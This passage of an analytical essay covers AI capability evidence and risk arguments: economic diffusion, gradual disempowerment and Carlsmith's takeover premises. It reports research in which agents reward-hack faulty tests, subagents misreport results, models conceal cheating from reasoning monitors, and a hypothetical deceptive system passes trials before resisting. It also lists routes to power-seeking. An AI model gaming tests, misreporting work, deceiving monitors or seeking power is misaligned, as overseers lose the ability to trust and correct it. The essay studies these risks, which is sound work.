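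A model with a 12-hour horizon, for example, fails half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, so it cannot be trusted with every task of that length. The model may finish much sooner than the person would, so the horizon does not measure how long it works unattended. If b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR needed new tasks because models were outgrowing the old ones, most of which took people eight hours or less. In March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed the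 human time without measuring it.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value behind a 12-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time might be wrong as well.

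In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying an AI system's time horizon by a given factor is equally hard at every length. Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the recent growth more impressive, since it occurred in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

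This evidence does not show that the growth extends beyond the kinds of task that METR tests. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, because a computer can check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the benchmark-based estimates from models' general capability scores, but that conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large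 gap.

### Research without an answer key

The CRUX project gave agents real research questions to find out how they handle work that no program can grade. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has drifted from the kind of data a model was built for. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings.

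Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' engineering was good. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, such as a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled the human researchers' own.

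The agents failed at deciding what to do when an idea didn't work. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small tests with artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed. A reviewer called this "a huge leap". Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both had spent less than half of their model budget when they finished.

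Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. This suggests that a few lines of code outside the model can make an agent persist, but that the problems with the research did not come from a lack of persistence.

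Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and much of the underlying record so that others could check their interpretation. The study's age is the more important limit. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model of the time, and developers have released several stronger ones since.

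Later evidence is similar but less stark. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI (2026) tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for employees. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

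### Capable once, reliable every time

Today's AI systems fail at some tasks that almost anybody could do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants of one problem and asked them repeatedly.

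The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Given several tries, the same models could solve a problem from every group, so they had the ability but did not apply it consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

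Kelly and colleagues built the test from problems that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so it overstates how often a model gets easy questions wrong in ordinary use. It also covers only single questions and answers, without tools. But an agent's work takes many steps, and small error rates accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, with no chance to correct itself, would complete a hundred steps without error about once in twenty attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would succeed about nine times in ten.

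### How all of these results can be true

Agents can reach a 12-hour horizon despite that arithmetic because they can correct mistakes that the environment exposes. A task of that length can involve hundreds of steps, but an unreliable agent can still finish by finding and repairing errors faster than they accumulate. A program that doesn't run produces an error message, and a failed test shows roughly where the fault is. In the CRUX experiments, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five.

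An earlier CRUX test fits this explanation. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. App development takes many steps, but a developer can check whether the app works after most of them.

Research gives a weaker signal. If an experiment finds nothing, the idea may be wrong or the experiment may be too small, and no error message shows which. The agents in the CRUX study repeatedly concluded that the idea was wrong when it was more likely that the experiment was too small. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but mixed them in with minor complaints, so the agents did not prioritize the serious ones.

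AI can do more than routine work. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the hardest in mathematics. Proving theorems is highly creative, but a computer can check every line of a proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep what works. How well agents do therefore depends less on how difficult or original the work is than on how quickly and clearly mistakes show up. The boundary between their strong and weak areas can move, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research quality could serve as a training signal. But both of their papers were poor, so they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or simply rejected everything.

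The tests also set different standards for success. METR's headline figure requires a model to succeed half the time, *Humanity's First Exam* requires consistency, and the CRUX reviewers asked whether a paper was good enough to publish. A firm that can easily discard failed attempts may accept a 50% success rate, while a hospital would need consistency. Reliability therefore affects which sectors can adopt agents, as well as what agents can do.

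Today's best agents meet the definition of a general agent given at the start to a considerable degree, most clearly in computer work that gives prompt feedback. They are weaker in open-ended projects, where someone has to notice that the plan itself is wrong, and simple perceptual mistakes still make them less dependable than their best results suggest.

The evidence only partly settles whether today's AI systems meet Carlsmith's criteria. As far as anyone can judge from behaviour, the agents that repaired their own machines and scheduled their own experiments were carrying out plans. This kind of behaviour doesn't establish strategic awareness, because an agent can fix a bug or publish an app without any model of who holds power over it. Neither a long time horizon nor a rejected research paper is evidence about strategic awareness.

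## Which risk arguments depend on AI spreading through the economy?

Several worries depend on AI spreading widely but not on agency. One is labour's falling share of income, the example used for the premise-removal test. Others are about wages, political power and the slow failure of institutions. These outcomes would require much less of any single system than a takeover would.

### Jobs and wages

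The argument that AI will impoverish workers usually runs like this:

1. AI can do most paid work for less than people charge.
2. It can do that work without a person taking part.
3. Employers in most sectors adopt it.
4. Displaced workers do not find enough new work at similar pay.
5. Therefore, workers lose much of their income.

Without wide adoption, the damage stays within a few occupations. In Restrepo's model, adoption is automatic because firms use computing power wherever it is most valuable. Once AI can do every job and computing power is abundant, the hourly wage for work that AI also does settles at A × c, where c is the computing power AI needs to do what a person does in an hour, and A is the value that one more unit of computing power adds to the economy's output. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 10 units, and each unit would add $3 of output elsewhere, the bookkeeper earns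 $30 an hour.

Wages stop rising as the economy grows, but they don't fall to zero, because hiring a person frees computing power for other uses. Suppose all the human work in an economy is worth 100 units of computing power. Workers receive half of all income when computers supply another 100 units, and 1 per cent when computers supply 9,900, though their wages are the same in both cases.

Restrepo suggests that an economy can keep growing without automating hospitality or live performance, but not without automating energy supply or logistics. People could keep jobs in hospitality and live performance, but their pay would be limited, because firms would automate the work if wages rose above the cost of the computing power needed to do it.

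The model supports a weaker conclusion than the argument claims. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, they would move there if their work were worth more inside the zone, so they must earn at least as much outside it. This result applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose a great deal. The reasoning fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because workers in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo expects AGI to ease such shortages by expanding supply.

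### Why radiologists still have jobs

Who gains financially from AI depends heavily on whether it can work without a person. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare AI that can do a job by itself with AI that can only advise a person who does the job. They find that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while advisory AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

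In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) simplifies their model to ask what happens when computing power becomes plentiful. The economy has a stock of problems that customers will pay for, and each solved problem is worth 1. The table shows the outcomes for an AI system that solves 60 per cent of problems on its own.

| Situation | Computing power earns | The owner of a problem earns | Workers |
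|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power is scarce | 0.6 | 0 | All have jobs, and their work saves computing power |
| Computing power is plentiful and AI is autonomous | 0 | 0.6 | Those who solve fewer than 60 per cent of problems lose their jobs |
| Computing power is plentiful but AI needs a person | 0 | 0 | They receive all the income, and their wages bunch together |

Computing power earns nothing just when AI can do the most, because some computers then stand idle and nobody will pay to rent one. The money goes to whoever controls the scarce problems. In Restrepo's model, most income goes instead to the owners of computing power, because extra computing power can always be put to good use.

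Garicano's model can produce a similar outcome if firms can create new problems cheaply enough. Creating one means specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If that costs 0.2, firms keep creating problems until computing power is scarce again and earns 0.4. If it costs 0.7, more than the AI's work is worth, they create none. Garicano concludes that people would become as redundant as horses only if AI is autonomous, computing power exceeds the available problems, and new problems cost too much to create.

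Garicano uses radiology as an example of work that still needs a person. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 models such as CheXNet were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. But American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. Radiologists earned an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Garicano's explanation is that real cases vary more than test cases and that liability for mistakes keeps a person in the job.

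Lack of autonomy is probably only part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that radiologists' case loads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster. Some imaging software also works autonomously. Healthcare in Europe describes LumineticsCore, which checks for eye damage from diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient, and ChestLink, which picks out normal chest X-rays so radiologists can concentrate on the rest.

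Neither product is close to being a general agent. In these models, "autonomous" means only that the software can finish a job without human action, and a program can do that with no aims beyond the job. The argument about wages would change completely without the premise that AI works alone, but it doesn't assume that AI has aims of its own.

Autonomy also depends partly on the law. A rule that a doctor must sign every report would shift income towards doctors, even if the AI itself didn't change. But Ide and Talamàs find that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so such rules would reduce it.

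### Power that no longer needs people

Income matters for politics too, because people who do necessary work can threaten to stop. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores what might happen if they lost that leverage. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very severe consequences. The central argument has four premises:

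1. AI and robots come to do most of the work that economies, governments and armies need.
2. A small elite owns or commands them.
3. The elite therefore stops depending on other people as workers and soldiers.
4. It uses its position to undo reforms, such as public education, that it no longer has a reason to support.
5. Therefore, most people lose their political power, and possibly their livelihoods.

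Carvalho describes how the elite could become so small. Governments that want growth and fear their rivals give AI companies looser rules than other firms. The companies use this advantage to absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. They could eventually bring a country to a halt by cutting off its access to AI. This scenario depends on competitors being unable to catch up, as Carvalho acknowledges. Mutual dependence could be lost even if competitors did catch up, so competition policy, which Carvalho recommends, would do more to restrain the companies than to restore ordinary people's bargaining power.

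The argument that AI could free an elite from needing other people's cooperation requires AI to spread to only some kinds of work. The elite could replace tax-paying workers, officials and soldiers with AI even if barbers never used it. If AI spread to none of those three groups, the elite would still need their cooperation. A small group might instead use a powerful unreleased system to stage a coup, but that argument has different premises.

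AI systems with aims of their own would, if anything, make this outcome harder to bring about. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes leak documents or work slowly. A would-be tyrant wants machines that do none of this. AI that reliably obeys its owner solves the owner's problem of control but leaves everyone else worse off.

Carvalho adds that people may stop learning skills once they expect AI to outperform them, and that human productivity could then collapse. This would undermine Restrepo's reassurance about total wages, because the imaginary zone without AGI protects workers only if they still know how to do the work.

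### Many small harms and one large shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, without any single disastrous system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the "decisive" risk of an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" risk:

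1. Many AI systems in wide use cause repeated harms, each of which society could survive.
2. The harms spread between economic, political and military systems and make one another worse.
3. Society loses resilience faster than it can rebuild it.
4. A shock then causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public debate, and hackers can get into critical systems through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

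Whether AI-related harms lead to collapse depends partly on how quickly society repairs the damage. Suppose society starts with a resilience of 100, AI-related harms remove 5 a year, and repairs restore 3. After 30 years, resilience has fallen to 40, and a shock of 50, which society could have absorbed at the start, causes a collapse. If slower adoption reduced the damage to 2 a year, repairs would keep up and society could still absorb the shock. This assumes that the damage comes from rapid change, but if it comes from the amount of AI in use, slower adoption only delays it.

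Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly between countries, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of what it disrupted recovered. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason for monitoring, and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

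In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar list of social harms seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential. They also note that Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on attackers, whereas they worry about people and companies using AI in their own interests. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on diffusion, because diffusion makes society fragile before the final shock. The shock doesn't have to be a cyberattack, since a financial crisis or a natural disaster could have the same effect. The argument also doesn't require general agents, since many kinds of flawed or misused software could do the damage.

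### Gradual disempowerment

No attack or sudden collapse is necessary in the scenario that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe. They start from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they can't run without them. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited how much damage they could do. The argument, in brief, is:

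1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and thought.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in almost every role.
3. Competition pushes firms, governments and individuals to make the substitution.
4. Votes, property and regulation fail to make up for the influence that people lose.
5. Therefore, people permanently lose the ability to steer their societies.

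Rentier states rely on revenue from oil or similar sources, so they have less need to tax their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect.

If AI takes people's jobs, taxing AI to pay everyone an income may backfire. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. This would solve an economic problem by relying more on political institutions, which face the same pressure to replace people.

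The milder possible outcome is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

This argument requires deeper diffusion than any of the others. A ministry that uses AI to draft letters still depends on its staff. For the argument to hold, the ministry must use AI so intensively that it could function without them. If that never happens, institutions will still need people and, by the first premise, that need will continue to protect people.

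Kulveit and colleagues write that the process can occur without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". No AI system has to seek power. For example, a company lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI is faster, and its competitors follow, though nobody intends the result. But the systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe also make investments, administer laws and police the streets. Such systems need considerable autonomy and, collectively, a very wide range of abilities, even if each one does only what its owner asks.

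Keeping a person involved may not be enough to prevent this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If the human members mostly approve what the assistant proposes, the team's work may drift away from human values even though a person still holds the job. In Garicano's model such a person would be well paid, so someone can earn a high income while having little influence over the work.

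### Would the owners lose control too?

Critics have asked who would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the Alignment Forum, argues that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely result would be a small and very powerful group of people, which is Carvalho's worry. The post's guess is that, if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

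One answer is that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends would have no income if she lost her shares. People can also keep nominal ownership of something after losing control of it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend what it collects. This comparison also helps the critics, because English and French kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution, which people notice.

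The critics' best point is that a few dozen heads of government and company bosses, with honest AI advisers to warn them, have strong reason to stop before they lose control themselves. Competition might prevent this, since a leader who keeps people in charge could fall behind one who doesn't. But the post argues that so few parties, dealing with one another repeatedly, should be able to agree on limits. This makes it doubtful that everybody would be disempowered, though the billions of people outside this group still could be.

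The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad if AI made decisions that served people better. That depends on whose interests the AI serves. Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions can gradually stop serving people's interests even while every AI system follows its local instructions. For example, a tax office's AI might maximise revenue as instructed without serving the minister or the taxpayers.

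In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment. Jedlička objects that both describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and that they include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies people organise, and their resistance could slow, divert or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. There are historical examples of both organised resistance and corporate influence, and neither paper gives a way to tell which would be stronger.

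### What slow diffusion changes

Slow diffusion makes some of these harms much easier to bear. Suppose AI will eventually shrink an occupation by 40 per cent, and that 3 per cent of its workers retire or leave each year. Employers who stop hiring will reach that size in about 17 years without dismissing anyone. If the change takes five years, only about 14 per cent of the original workforce will have left, and employers will dismiss roughly another quarter. Slow diffusion still harms some people, mainly young people who would have entered the occupation.

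Restrepo's model contains a similar contrast. When a shortage of computing power limits the speed of automation, workers move gradually from one task to another and total wages rise throughout. When computing power is plentiful and the speed depends on new algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and some wages drop suddenly. Workers' share of income approaches zero in both cases.

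Some harm can occur before AI spreads through the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace. Jedlička says some of the most consequential disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI.

A slow harm can also be hard to see. Relative disempowerment might coincide with strong growth and rising consumption, so the usual economic statistics would look healthy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may escape notice until people have ceded their authority. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related difficulty in attributing harm. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, but researchers still disagree about which social harms social media causes.

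*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about slow change, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is persuasive where the harm is visible and people keep the means to act on it. For example, a government can raise unemployment benefits as jobs disappear. It is much harder for people to revive a skill that nobody has practised for 20 years, or to regain influence over a state that needs neither their taxes nor their labour.

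Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence directly. Their measures include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems. They leave open how to recognise when the loss becomes irreversible.

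## Which risk arguments depend on agents that pursue goals, and which on neither idea?

The arguments about wide use can hold even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. The takeover argument is about systems that pursue goals nobody intended and work against the people who try to stop them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split this argument into six premises and gave each a probability, which makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on.

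### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about systems that combine agentic planning and strategic awareness, as defined earlier, with advanced capability. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It doesn't have to match people at everything. It may consist of many smaller programs, so Drexler's collection of limited services would qualify if the services together had agentic planning and strategic awareness, even if no single service did.

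Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and all of them refer to the years up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability given in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
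| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six numbers multiply to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. This claim is broader because it has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to power-seeking.

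These figures are now a historical record of how one author's opinion changed. The structure is still useful because a reader can substitute new numbers. Someone who thinks events have already shown the first two premises to be true, and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, gets about 10 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also mislead. Six premises at 90 per cent each give only 53 per cent, and six at 80 per cent give 26 per cent, so an author who avoids sounding certain will end up with a low total. One commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised this problem and thought that the evidence didn't justify 95 per cent confidence in escaping disaster. Another defended the method, saying that good forecasters break questions up because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Carlsmith got 5 per cent again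 with only three premises, but admitted that this was a weak check for someone already used to the longer version. The lowest and highest inputs that seemed reasonable to Carlsmith gave totals of about 1 and about 40 per cent, a range too wide to give much idea of how likely a takeover is.

### Removing agency, then removing diffusion

Carlsmith expects some agents to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. A system with a long task to finish will usually do better with more money and computing power, and it will fail if someone switches it off. It could therefore seek power without hating people or valuing power for its own sake.

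This reasoning applies only to agents. Carlsmith contrasts a rogue agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stay where it is. An AI system that doesn't seek power can still do a great deal of harm, but only with the power people have given it, and it won't resist when they take that power back. So it is hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it threatened everyone. Harms that copy themselves, such as computer worms, come closest to an exception. A worm keeps spreading without a plan, but it doesn't anticipate what the people fighting it will do next.

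Carlsmith's argument depends much less on AI spreading widely than on AI pursuing goals. Its premises refer to deployed systems, but a deployment can be small, and one capable system with sufficient access could be enough to disempower humanity. Many competing systems could also do so. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single human rules it.

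Carlsmith lists ways in which a system might gain power, including hacking, stealing or earning money, renting computers, deceiving or paying people, and developing new technology. Few of these depend on how many firms use AI. Automated infrastructure is an exception, because an AI system could more easily take over a factory or a fleet of drones that ran without human workers. Wide diffusion of AI would therefore make a takeover easier by automating more of this infrastructure.

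The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names the few adopters that matter in its scenario: the AI companies, the government and the military. It predicts that AI companies will adopt their own systems fastest, since they are expert users and face little regulation. Hospitals and factories could take decades to reorganise around AI without slowing that adoption.

### Is a takeover a "speculative" risk?

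Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may turn out to be zero and research could establish this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, they say, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can know yet. They put takeover in the same class as the asteroid because the risk rests on assumptions about AI systems that may be false.

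The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction, arguing that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Unknown facts, such as a government's secret plans or whether future AI systems will behave like agents, could settle the question for either risk. The group also argues that the label encourages a dangerous habit of dismissing risks because they depend on unproven assumptions. Some commentators did this in early March 2020, when it was unproven how COVID-19 would spread outside China and they dismissed the possibility of a pandemic.

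Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research could show some takeover scenarios to be impossible. That makes research more valuable, but it is no reason to prepare less in the meantime. Astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by tracking it closely, and they would have been foolish to wait for certainty if a deflection mission had needed years of preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, so they are not proposing to ignore the risk. They differ from their critics mainly over whether anyone should take burdensome precautions before the uncertainty is resolved.

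### Earning trust in small matters

Narayanan and Kapoor's more substantial objection is that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less important work long before anyone trusted it with great responsibility. They apply this to the well-known thought experiment in which a system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and they argue that its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. They also expect agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period to be more useless than dangerous. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, circled endlessly to hit the same targets and never finished the race.

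This is a good answer to the usual paperclip story, in which the machine is brilliant but takes its instructions too literally, because trials expose that kind of fault. If a system misbehaves at random in 1 per cent of its jobs, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it will misbehave at least once in 300 trial jobs.

A system that misbehaved only when it expected to succeed would pass all 300 trials, and 3,000 more. It would need to have a goal beyond the current job, recognise when people were testing it, and judge that waiting was worthwhile. Carlsmith doesn't assume that this behaviour is common, and calls it fairly specific because it requires a particular pattern of incentives. But such a system might keep behaving well long after deployment, until some crisis made resistance less risky, so people couldn't distinguish it from a trustworthy system by a long record of good conduct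 alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and put further safeguards around the model in case they miss it. Unlike an employer with a dishonest employee, they can also run the same model thousands of times in invented situations. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usefulness of looking inside a model depends on how its developers designed it and how much they invest in the tools for doing so.

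The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they buy time, but doubts that they would hold against much more capable AI. Ordinary computer security works because most attackers put limited effort into any one target and users can assume that their own spam filter isn't trying to harm them. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its staff, so it also checks their loyalties.

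On this question, the gradual path to trust is weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. It works only if the early tests measure the trait that matters later, and skill at small jobs is little evidence about what a system would do with real power. It also assumes that systems get responsibility only after proving themselves, but an AI company may put its newest model to work on its own research code within days. The model then has access to some of the most sensitive computers in the world before any hospital has tried it. The critics have shown that a patient, deceptive system could pass behavioural tests, but showing that ordinary training produces such a system would take evidence about real models.

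### Cheating that spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how a model's behavior changes when it works in a team. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents could also cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

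When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work. Adding a single sentence to tell agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also increased cheating. Vaid found that 30 of 68 cheated with the sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

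Catching the cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When agents saw one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

The model and the rule against cheating stayed the same, but the agents' behaviour changed depending on what else they could read. A company that tested the agents one at a time would have approved them and then found them cheating in teams. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a system's record in small matters.

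However, the cheating is not evidence of a hidden plan, because agents with lasting goals of their own would probably have behaved more consistently. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over using only written notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

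Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so not every model is susceptible, at least in this setting. Baker and colleagues (2025), whom Vaid cites, found behaviour closer to concealment. They trained models with a reward that penalised signs of cheating in the models' written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to.

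Together these results support two steps in the takeover argument, that training can leave unwanted behaviour in place and that monitoring can fail to reveal it. Neither experiment shows an agent choosing to seek power, which goes well beyond passing a faulty test.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, gave the Hinton Lectures. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one individual against the American military. He thinks the chance of this is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

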